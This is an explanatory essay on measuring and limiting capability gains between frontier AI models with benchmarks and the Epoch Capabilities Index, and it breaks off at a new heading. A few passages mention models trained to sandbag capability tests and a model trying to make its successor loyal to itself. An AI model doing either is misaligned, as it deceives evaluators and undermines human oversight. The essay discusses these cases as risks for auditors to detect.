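# Benchmark gains and composite capability indices as the measure of a permitted step between AI models

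## What a limit on one model's gain is, and why measure it with benchmarks

Companies at the front of AI development release a more capable model every few months. Some people, many of them employees of those companies, want to be able to slow these releases down, which is usually called pacing. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for a slowdown, because the world does not yet have them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an essay from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan read the letter as mainly an argument about the danger that companies will soon automate AI research itself.

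One candidate for such a tool is a limit on the gain from one model to the next. It needs a reference model, which is the earlier model that an assessor compares the new one against, and a permitted step, which is the largest gain in capability that the rule allows between the two. If the reference model stands at 150 on some scale and the permitted step is 5, the next model may reach at most 155. A permitted step does little on its own, since a developer could take a 5-point step every week, so it usually comes with a minimum interval between models. A 5-point step and a six-month interval together limit progress to 10 points a year. With only the interval, a developer could wait six months and then jump 30 points.

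The limit is meant to keep each model close enough to the last that experience with the last still applies. People who have run a model for some months know how it fails, what its users try to misuse it for and which safeguards hold, and that knowledge is much less useful if the next model is very different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes a similar assumption. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too unlike the dangerous ones to teach much about them; it would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth taking the time to study. He does not propose a cap on the distance between models, but a cap is a fairly natural idea if lessons from one model apply only to models close to it.

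Developers already reason this way when they judge whether a model is safe to release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model the developer earlier judged safe enough to release, the developer infers that the new model's biological risk is acceptable too. A permitted step relaxes that test by allowing the new model to be more capable than the old one, up to a set limit.

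### Scores, harnesses and indices

Limiting a model's capability gain requires a number for capability, and most such numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems scored by the share a model solves. The score also depends on the harness, the software that determines the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. A model with a calculator and five tries will usually beat the same model without them. A score gain, the difference between two models' scores on one benchmark, is therefore meaningful only if both models were tested under the same conditions.

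A single benchmark covers a narrow field, so some proposals use a composite index, which gives each model one number computed from its scores on many benchmarks. The best-known public example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, which is based on the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The paper's method resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing, and estimates the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. Two models can then be compared even if they were tested on partly different benchmarks.

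The frontier is the highest value any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models on the ECI lists OpenAI's o1 at 142.67 in December 2024, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.63 on 31 March 2025 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.06 on 16 April 2025. If the permitted step were 3 points, whether o3 passed would depend on the reference model. It would have failed against o1, OpenAI's previous record-holder, with a gain of 4.4 points, but passed against Gemini, the frontier at the time, with a gain of 2.4. A minimum interval between models could give the reverse result, because o3 came four months after o1 but only sixteen days after Gemini.

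A rule that starts from the frontier lets a company that has fallen behind catch up in one step, and the world has at least some experience with models at that level. But that experience may be another company's. OpenAI's engineers would have known little about how Gemini misbehaves inside Google, and the lessons might not carry over between models with different training. A rule that starts from each company's own last model takes this into account, but it locks in the lead of whichever company is ahead.

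It is also difficult to decide which models a limit should count. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. If a rule covered only released models, a company could take several steps internally and show the assessor only one.

### Why not simply limit computing power

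The obvious alternative is to limit compute, the computing power used to train a model. This has the advantage that an auditor can count chips and hours before the model exists, whereas benchmarks can be run only after it has been trained.

The same compute produces more capability each year. Epoch AI's web article *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which shares its title with the paper, combines Epoch's capability estimates with data on training compute and finds that better software cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability about sixfold each year. If that rate held for two years, a fixed amount of compute would produce the capability that required 36 times as much at the start. Capability would therefore rise rapidly even if every developer complied with a constant cap on compute.

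Gains also come from what happens after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then use methods such as reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. These methods have produced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI has published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and proposes it as a shared yardstick. From that record Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that pretraining strength changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The data come from one company, and Zvi reports the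 philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Still, GPT-5.2 is noticeably more capable than GPT-4 in use.

The ECI provides similar evidence. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and heavier reinforcement learning arrived. Epoch AI's later analysis of the frontier puts the gain at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models of September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The rough match in timing does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a cap that counted every phase of training would catch part of these gains. It would miss the part that comes from better methods, which a test of the finished model would catch if it covered the right abilities.

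### From a basket of benchmarks to a speed limit

The idea of capping progress by test results predates the current debate. In a 2023 online discussion of limits on training compute, one participant suggested allowing an average improvement of no more than X% per year across a basket of leading benchmarks. The commenter argued that this would catch gains from extra compute, software speed-ups and fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks), and that the data already existed because research teams rank their models on benchmarks anyway.

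By the next day the commenter had noticed a weakness. Limiting how quickly developers may improve on the problems in the basket gives them a reason to move to problems outside it, where narrow systems might leap ahead of general ones. The commenter suggested running the large language models on a benchmark for each new field as it appeared, using their low score as the starting level, and letting the limit there grow at the same percentage rate as the rest. This works only if somebody first notices the new field.

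The commenter also saw little incentive to cheat, since journals would refuse to publish results above the limit. That argument is weaker now, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use does not need a journal. Another suggestion in the same discussion is more convincing today. It was to treat the basket of benchmarks like the basket economists use to measure inflation, cap training compute directly, and use the benchmarks only to adjust the cap.

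The most detailed recent proposal is broadly similar. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts of AI development, sets out options for US regulation. One would require companies to use a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70%, to serve outside customers with existing models, and perhaps another 25% for published safety research. That leaves about 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure frontier capability, including that of unreleased models, with something like the ECI, and adjust the minimums accordingly. The group would add private benchmarks to make the index harder to game, and might weight it towards risky abilities such as automating AI research.

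Another option would restrict which models companies may use for AI research. The main version would allow only models that finished training at least nine months ago. An index version, described as more complicated, would allow only models below a certain ECI value. If the frontier advances 14 ECI points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind it. If progress were twice as fast, the same model would be 21 points behind, so the age rule becomes stricter as the danger grows, without anyone having to compute an index. A fixed ceiling in points also holds when progress speeds up, but only if the assessor measures correctly and resists pressure to raise it.

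The group acknowledges that measurement is the weak point. A company that wanted to avoid tighter rules could train its models to underperform on tests of AI research ability, which is known as sandbagging. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the models further on AI research tasks, to bring out hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's work for signs of training to sandbag. That seems plausible for blatant sandbagging, but auditors would need far more access than they need to run a public benchmark.

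The group also has a deeper reservation, that the pace of progress is only a stand-in for risk, and this applies at least as strongly to a permitted step. If a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one instead of to people, it should withdraw the model, but a rule about speed doesn't require that. A badly misaligned model that is one point better than its predecessor would satisfy any permitted step. The group would therefore prefer to cap assessed risk directly, at something like 1% existential risk per month, if a government could run such a regime well. It concedes that these assessments are subjective and easier for a hostile government to abuse. Capability and compute are cruder measures, but an outsider can check them.

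In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", but he attaches no benchmark, index or number to those limits. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Amodei also raised a possible "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Amodei would have each company admit outside evaluators with the standing of employees, who could check training as well as finished models. He regards this access as the key to verifying any pacing commitment. An index limit would need it too, since without it a regulator has only the scores that companies choose to report.

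On 30 November 2026, Amodei recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. These waits delay the new model's contribution to research but don't limit how large the next gain may be. As a rough gauge, a frontier that climbs 14 points a year moves about half a point in 14 days and two to three and a half points in 60 to 90 days.

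### A limit per model, a ceiling and a monitor

A rule can use a capability index in three ways, each with different requirements. One is the permitted step, which limits how much each model may gain. Because this limit depends only on differences between scores, nobody has to decide what a score of 155 means in practice, but a five-point gain has to mean about the same at 150 as at 170. The limit also sets no maximum score, so models gaining five points every six months would eventually reach any level.

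A ceiling is a fixed level that no model may pass, or that no model may pass if a company wants to use it for some purpose, as in the index version of AI Futures Project's research rule. To use a ceiling, the assessor has to know which level is dangerous. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026) calls for "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI gives no values for the thresholds, and it favours perplexity alongside other evaluations as the measure. A series of ceilings works somewhat like a permitted step measured from fixed levels instead of earlier models. But a developer may jump the whole distance between two ceilings at once, so their spacing matters a great deal.

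An index used as a monitor binds developers only indirectly, by triggering other rules when it passes some level or its trend suddenly steepens, as in the plan to adjust compute shares. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier design, used evaluations of dangerous capabilities similarly. Developers would pause certain work if a model failed, under arrangements that ranged from voluntary pauses to a legal duty. In simulations on synthetic data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up in the composite index within two to three months. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since used the ECI to estimate an acceleration of about that size at Anthropic.

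A monitor tolerates measurement errors best, because a trend across many models can absorb an error in one of them. But its alarm comes only after a speedup has begun. If the frontier's rate of gain doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the frontier would rise by five to seven points in the two to three months before the alarm, more than the whole gain from o1 to o3. A per-model limit could stop a single large jump before release, but it requires an accurate score for that one model, and the statistical margin around a single model's score can be as wide as the step. For example, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 overlap.

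Company announcements and press reports up to 4 December 2026 show no law, accord or company policy that limits how many benchmark or index points one model may gain. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for an industry standard with a first limit on development "measured by some key metric". According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei's November outline for legislation includes safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further, but no limit in points. A clause in a statute or a company's safety framework could have gone unreported, but a rule this unusual would probably have drawn comment.

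## Measuring the gain on a single benchmark

The simplest rule for a permitted step lets the next model score at most a fixed number of points more than the reference model on a chosen benchmark. An assessor can check this by subtracting one score from the other. But five points near the top of a scale usually represent a much larger improvement than five points in the middle, so the rule needs a better unit or has to be limited to scores away from the ends of the scale. It also needs a benchmark that stays useful over time, which is rare.

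### Three ways to state a gain

A step from a model that scores 50% to one that scores 55% is a gain of five percentage points, and so are the steps from 90% to 95% and from 94% to 99%.

An assessor could instead measure the share of the weaker model's errors that the better model removes. Going from 50% to 55% removes 10% of the errors, going from 90% to 95% removes half, and going from 94% to 99% removes 83%. Someone who relies on the model would notice that last gain, because a model at 99% fails a sixth as often as one at 94%.

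The remaining option is to measure the gain as the difference between the two models' log-odds. A model that solves a task with probability p has odds of success of p/(1-p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of those odds. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a score of 90%, where the odds are 9 to 1, has log-odds of 2.20. A five-point rise is a gain of 0.20 from 50% to 55%, 0.75 from 90% to 95%, and 1.84 from 94% to 99%.

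Log-odds and the error share give similar results near the top of the scale but not near the bottom. A model that goes from 5% to 10% has doubled the number of tasks it can do but removed only about 5% of its errors. Its gain in log-odds is 0.75, the same as that of a model that goes from 90% to 95%.

The gain a limit permits depends heavily on the unit used. If the reference model scores 5%, a limit of ten percentage points lets the next model reach 15%, a limit of one third of the remaining errors lets it reach 37%, and a limit of 0.4 log-odds lets it reach only 7%. If the reference model scores 50%, the same limits allow 60%, 67% and 60%. At 90%, they allow 100%, 93% and 93%, so the ten-point limit no longer restricts the next model at all.

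Log-odds also have a theoretical advantage. If the chance of solving a task rises along an S-shaped logistic curve as models become more capable, equal gains in capability produce equal gains in log-odds. Epoch AI uses such a curve for its composite index. Real benchmarks need not follow this curve, and how closely they do depends on which tasks their designers happened to include.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a model the company began to release in September 2026, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many benchmarks. The scores below are OpenAI's, and the gains are calculated from them.

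| Benchmark | Sol | Astra | Points gained | Errors removed | Log-odds gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% | 0.84 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 | 86% | 2.12 |
| ExploitGym (turning known software flaws into attacks) | 30.3% | 42.4% | 12.1 | 17% | 0.53 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 92.5% | 95.0% | 2.5 | 33% | 0.43 |
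| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 1.4 | 26% | 0.31 |

Astra's largest gain over Sol in points was on Terminal-Bench, but in log-odds its gain on FrontierMath was two and a half times its gain on Terminal-Bench. Astra made about a third fewer errors than Sol on both Terminal-Bench and ARC-AGI-2, although it gained eight times as many points on Terminal-Bench as on ARC-AGI-2. A limit of ten points would have stopped Astra on three of these five tests, and so would a limit of 0.5 log-odds. A limit of 35% of the remaining errors would have stopped it only on FrontierMath. A developer that could choose the unit after seeing its results would have a lot of room to choose a favourable one.

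### Ceilings, floors and the range of a test

A benchmark separates models well only if its tasks are about as hard as those models can manage. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 at 92% on GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, and at 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Medium 3 both score 0% after rounding on the main set of FrontierMath problems, although their composite index scores differ by more than five points.

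Researchers call a benchmark saturated when it has reached the upper end of this range. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) requires that the top models' scores be statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are alike but well short of that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better model may still make a large gain. This matters for a limit because a saturated benchmark can't register such a gain. In its slides, EvalEval Coalition (2026) gives ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, as a case of stagnation that a breakthrough could end. It also points out that regulation needs stable measuring tools, while benchmarks become less able to separate models over time. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

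A benchmark measures ability precisely only over a limited range. Its designers can widen the range by mixing easy and hard questions, but this makes the measurement noisier within the original range. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and a model's log-odds of solving each one equal its ability minus the question's difficulty. If every question is equally hard, the standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.06 log-odds for a model that solves half of them and 0.23 for a much stronger model that solves 98%. If the difficulties are instead spread evenly over a range of ten log-odds, centered on the same difficulty, the standard error is about 0.10 for the weaker model and 0.12 for the stronger one. Anyone setting a limit on the gains of models that don't exist yet should probably accept the extra noise.

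This loss of precision near the ceiling does not show in percentage points. On a test of 41 problems, the standard error of a score (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 8 points for a model that solves half of them and about 2.4 points for a model that solves 40, so the second score looks much more precise. In log-odds, the standard error rises from 0.3 to 1.0, because one more mistake by the second model would double its number of errors.

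A perfect score is even less useful. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the task is also to turn known flaws into working attacks, and Sol scored 78.5%. The log-odds of 100% are infinite, and an assessor can conclude only that Astra is at least good enough to solve everything in the set. OpenAI then built a version using flaws from the previous three months, partly because models might have seen the older ones in training. Astra scored 39.0% on it and Sol 5.5%. A stronger successor could still score higher on that test, but OpenAI both built and ran it.

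Log-odds are also undefined at a score of zero, because zero has no logarithm. Statisticians often avoid this by adding half a success and half a failure to the counts, but the result then depends on the amount added. It is safer not to use a benchmark to set the limit if the reference model scores zero on it.

Saturation may also mean that the benchmark has stopped measuring what it used to. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim about an ability only if someone has validated the benchmark for that kind of system, and that the same test can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories. A permitted step compares two systems, often with different training histories. If a developer trained the new model much more heavily on contest problems than the old one, a ten-point gain on a contest benchmark probably overstates how much better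 the new model is at mathematics in general.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 under a ten-point limit

FrontierMath is a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote with professional mathematicians. Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, when the easier tiers began to separate the best models less well. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5%, and Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated in September 2026, fourteen months after the launch.

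A limit of ten points would have allowed the early gains. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% by solving six of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. That is eight points above the score at launch, but more than twice as high. In log-odds the gain is about 1.0, five times the gain from 50% to 55%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, a gain of six points that the limit would also have allowed.

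A ten-point limit would have started to restrict gains in the middle of the scale. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* puts GPT-5.4 Pro at 38%, 19 points above Gemini 3 Pro. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported 48% for a system of cooperating AI agents. That system solved 23 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18. The gain is ten points between the rounded scores, which the limit allows, but 10.4 between the exact scores, which exceeds it. Each problem is worth 2.1 points, so the limit amounts to four more solved problems, and the rule should probably be written that way.

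In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the FrontierMath Tier 4 problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 12 faulty problems and removed 7 others, which left 43, two of them public. An assessor can't measure a gain by subtracting a score on the old set from a score on the new one, and so would have had to run the reference model again on the new set before applying any limit.

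On the corrected set, whether Astra passed a ten-point limit would have depended on the reference model. Astra's 97.6% is equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems. That is 14.6 points above Sol, OpenAI's previous model, so Astra would have failed a limit measured from Sol. It is only 9.8 points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest score before Astra in OpenAI's table, at 87.8%. Astra would therefore have passed by 0.2 points if the limit were measured from the frontier. 量子位 gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2% where OpenAI gives it 87.8%, a difference of one problem.

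After Astra, the limit would have had no effect, since a perfect score is only 2.4 points higher than Astra's. If the rule had been in force from the start, with a minimum interval of six months between models, the climb from 5% to 97.6% would have taken at least ten steps and about five years. But developers could have kept improving their models at everything except Tier 4 problems, or trained them to deliberately underperform on those.

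The noise is also large compared with the limit. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI withholds from OpenAI, a difference Epoch AI doesn't regard as statistically significant. If two models each solve a little under half of 48 problems, chance alone typically moves the difference between their scores by around ten points, or somewhat less if they tend to solve the same problems. Reducing this to two points would take about 1,250 problems, and problems that can take experts weeks to solve aren't available in such numbers.

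Finally, the benchmark checks only the final answer, so a correct guess and a full derivation both earn one point. At launch, all models together had solved three problems, and 量子位 writes that their solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models had not properly justified. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. The gain in score can therefore leave out an improvement that a mathematician would notice at once.

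### One model, two scores

All of these gains are valid only if the test conditions stayed the same. The clearest example of a score changing with the conditions is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

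The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. The two headline figures also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, so changing the harness alone raises the score by about 36 points.

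In the Standard harness, the score also depends on the effort setting. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, 35.2% with reasoning switched off, and 62.7% at maximum effort. In the Provider Adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, and always at a lower cost. It isn't obvious why low effort should be worse than no reasoning. A developer that wanted to report a small gain could choose a harness and effort setting that produced one.

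Many readers saw a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which suggests a gain of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter and the 7.8% from the Standard harness, and notes that TNW had published the comparison without that caveat. With both models in the Standard harness, the gain is 55 points. Astra would still have failed any plausible limit, but if the true gain had been smaller, mixing harnesses could have decided whether it passed.

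ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing models because every model gets the same interface. A safety limit depends more on what a model can do once its users have the best available tools, and the Standard harness badly understated this for Astra. An assessor should probably test both models in the strongest harness available for each, and retest the old model whenever a better one appears. Otherwise the assessor will mistake gains from a better harness for gains from the new model.

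Even so, a rule that assesses only models would miss some gains. The system of agents that scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4 ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% on its own. *AI co-mathematician* attributes the 29-point gain to parallel lines of investigation, enforced rounds of review and better tools. A legislator who cares about what AI can do, rather than what a company trains, would have to count this gain even though it involved no new model.

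Token budgets and repeated attempts also change the size of a gain. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because recent models kept running out. Epoch AI then reran only some of the stronger models. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both.

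On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Allowing four attempts instead of one reduces Astra's gain over Sol from 32.1 to 30.5 percentage points but increases it from 1.8 to 4.0 in log-odds. A limit on the gain therefore has to specify both the number of attempts and the unit.

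### Are sudden jumps real?

A rule against large steps works best if developers can predict them. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

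Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule produced many of these jumps. A score can rise sharply even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, and a model earns a point only if all are correct. A model that gets each digit right 60% of the time earns the point in about 8% of cases. At 80% per digit the figure is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%. When Schaeffer and his co-authors regraded arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models with a measure that gave partial credit, the jumps turned into fairly smooth curves.

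The jump can still be dangerous. A person who needs the whole answer gets almost nothing from a model that is right 8% of the time but a great deal from one that is right 77% of the time, and the same is true of someone who wants a working cyberattack. The reply is more useful for forecasting. If an assessor scores partial progress as well as complete solutions, a steady rise in the partial score gives some warning before the complete score rises sharply.

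More recent arguments concern which tasks are in the test. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical model that suddenly solves 60 more of the original 300 FrontierMath problems, a gain of 20 points. Better training may have improved the model's mathematics generally, or the 60 problems may have been similar and all required one skill the model had lacked. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking at which problems the model solved.

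Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that some jumps on single tasks are genuine. ARC Prize found a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has understood a game's mechanics. It had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people even when they finished a game. Partial credit might not smooth out such jumps, because there may be little partial success to record before the model understands the game. But the 36-point difference between harnesses shows that a score can also jump a long way when the model hasn't changed.

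The practical question for a permitted step is whether the assessor could have predicted the gain from the previous model. An assessor who had only the old model's Standard score on ARC-AGI-3 had little chance of predicting the gain on that benchmark. The gain on FrontierMath Tier 4 was easier to follow because the record rose through 13%, 19%, 38% and 48% before it reached the eighties, although the problem set changed during the last part of that rise.

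### Using one benchmark as a tripwire

A ten-point limit on one benchmark is reasonable for a while if both models score between roughly 20% and 80%. In that range, ten points is worth between 0.40 and 0.54 log-odds, so it hardly matters whether a rule uses percentage points or log-odds. But models don't stay in that range for long. The best scores on Tier 4 went from 19% to 83% in less than a year, and a legislature would struggle to replace a benchmark named in a statute that quickly.

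A tripwire is a fixed score on a narrow test that triggers further action, such as a closer inspection or a pause before release. The Effective Altruism Forum post is sceptical of reading anything into the size of a gain, but it accepts that benchmarks can show whether a model has reached a particular milestone. An assessor who uses a tripwire needs to know only whether the model has reached that score, not whether ten points are worth the same everywhere on the scale.

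Very hard benchmarks are bad at measuring steps between models, but they suit tripwires. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems $300 per problem to settle them. Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four systems solved none. A ten-point limit on this benchmark would let the next model solve up to eight problems, four times as many as Astra, and the benchmark couldn't rank the four systems that scored zero. A tripwire at five solved problems would be easy to apply.

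It would also be fairly resistant to luck. The systems have to write each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so they cannot score by guessing the answer. The fixed budget and published harness remove much of the ambiguity that surrounded ARC-AGI-3. A developer could still train its model to underperform on the test, and an assessor could miss an ability that appears only with a larger budget. Solving old conjectures is not dangerous in itself, so a regulator would want a test of the same design for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

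## Building a composite index with item response theory

A limit on one benchmark stops working once models score near its maximum, and the benchmark that replaces it has a different unit. Schools had the same problem with exams. If one student gets 80% on an easy exam and another gets 60% on a hard one, the percentages don't show which student knows more. Psychometricians, including Georg Rasch and Frederic Lord, solved this in the 1950s and 1960s with item response theory, which estimates each student's ability together with the difficulty of each question (an "item"). Comparing the exams requires some overlap, such as a group of students who answered questions from both. Their results show how much harder the second exam is, so the examiner can compare students who took only one.

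The ECI rates models and benchmarks on the same scale, much as chess websites rate players and puzzles. On those websites, a player has about an even chance of solving a puzzle with the same rating.

### The formula

Anson Ho and colleagues set out the calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is

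score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the S-shaped logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The quantity α × (C − D) is the log-odds of the score, so each extra unit of capability adds α to it.

A benchmark's slope determines how much a given gain in capability changes the score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that goes from 145 to 150 should gain 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. A permitted step of five index points therefore corresponds to different score gains on different benchmarks.

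A steeper benchmark separates similar models better but stays useful for less time. A model's index must rise about 13 points for its score to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 points on WeirdML. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, it crosses that range in less than a year on ARC-AGI and in two and a half years on WeirdML.

### An example with three benchmarks

Suppose benchmark A has a difficulty of 0, benchmark B has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A harder benchmark, E, with a difficulty of 5 and the same slope, arrives later. The formula gives these scores:

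| Capability of the model | Score on A | Score on B | Score on E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 12% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 95% | 50% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 98% | 73% |

An assessor sees only the scores and has to infer the benchmarks' difficulties and the model's capability from them. The first model's 73% on A is a log-odds of 1, and its 27% on B is a log-odds of −1. If the two slopes are equal, B is 2 units harder than A. The assessor can set A's difficulty to 0, which makes B's difficulty 2 and the model's capability 1.

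Now a developer reports only one score for a new model, 73% on B. That is a log-odds of 1, so its capability is 1 above B's difficulty, which is 3. Although the new model was not tested on A, the assessor can place it 2 units above the first model and predict that it would score about 95% on A. This works only because an earlier model was tested on both benchmarks. Without such a model, the scores would fit equally well whether B was 2 units harder than A or 20.

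The example also shows how the index keeps rising after a benchmark saturates. A model that goes from 5 to 6 gains half a percentage point on A, too little for an assessor to notice, and 23 points on E. This is the same one-unit gain on the index as going from 1 to 2. But somebody has to write E before B saturates, and some models have to get informative scores on both B and E.

Real scores rarely agree this closely. Suppose a model scores 88% on A, which implies a capability of 2, and 73% on B, which implies 3. The capability that minimizes the sum of the squared errors in the two predicted scores is about 2.9. B has much more influence than A because A's curve is nearly flat at this level. Going from 2 to 3 raises the predicted score on A by only 7 points, but on B by 23. This is what Epoch AI means when it says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. Nobody sets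 these weights by hand, and they change as models improve.

### Preparing the scores

The table of real scores has many more gaps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs and about seven scores per model. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and took the rest from outside sources, which often used different harnesses for different models. The published index had grown to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

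Every score has to lie between 0 and 1, so the index leaves out leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head votes. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains how both ends of the scale are then adjusted. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so Epoch AI sets 25% to zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. If a known share of a benchmark's questions is faulty, Epoch AI also raises the scores so that the best attainable score counts as 100%. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% becomes about 63%, and Gemini 3 Pro's 19% becomes about 32%. This adjustment increases the gain between them from 19 points to 31. If a model has scores on both the old and the corrected FrontierMath, only the newer one counts.

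Most recent models also have several effort settings. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across these settings, to capture the upper end of what the model can do. One index value can therefore combine a mathematics score at high effort with a coding score at medium effort.

Taking the highest score favours models with more test runs. If five settings are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. A developer that wanted a small measured gain could run the old model at every setting and the new one at only one or two. A rule should fix the list of settings for both models.

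### Fitting everything at once

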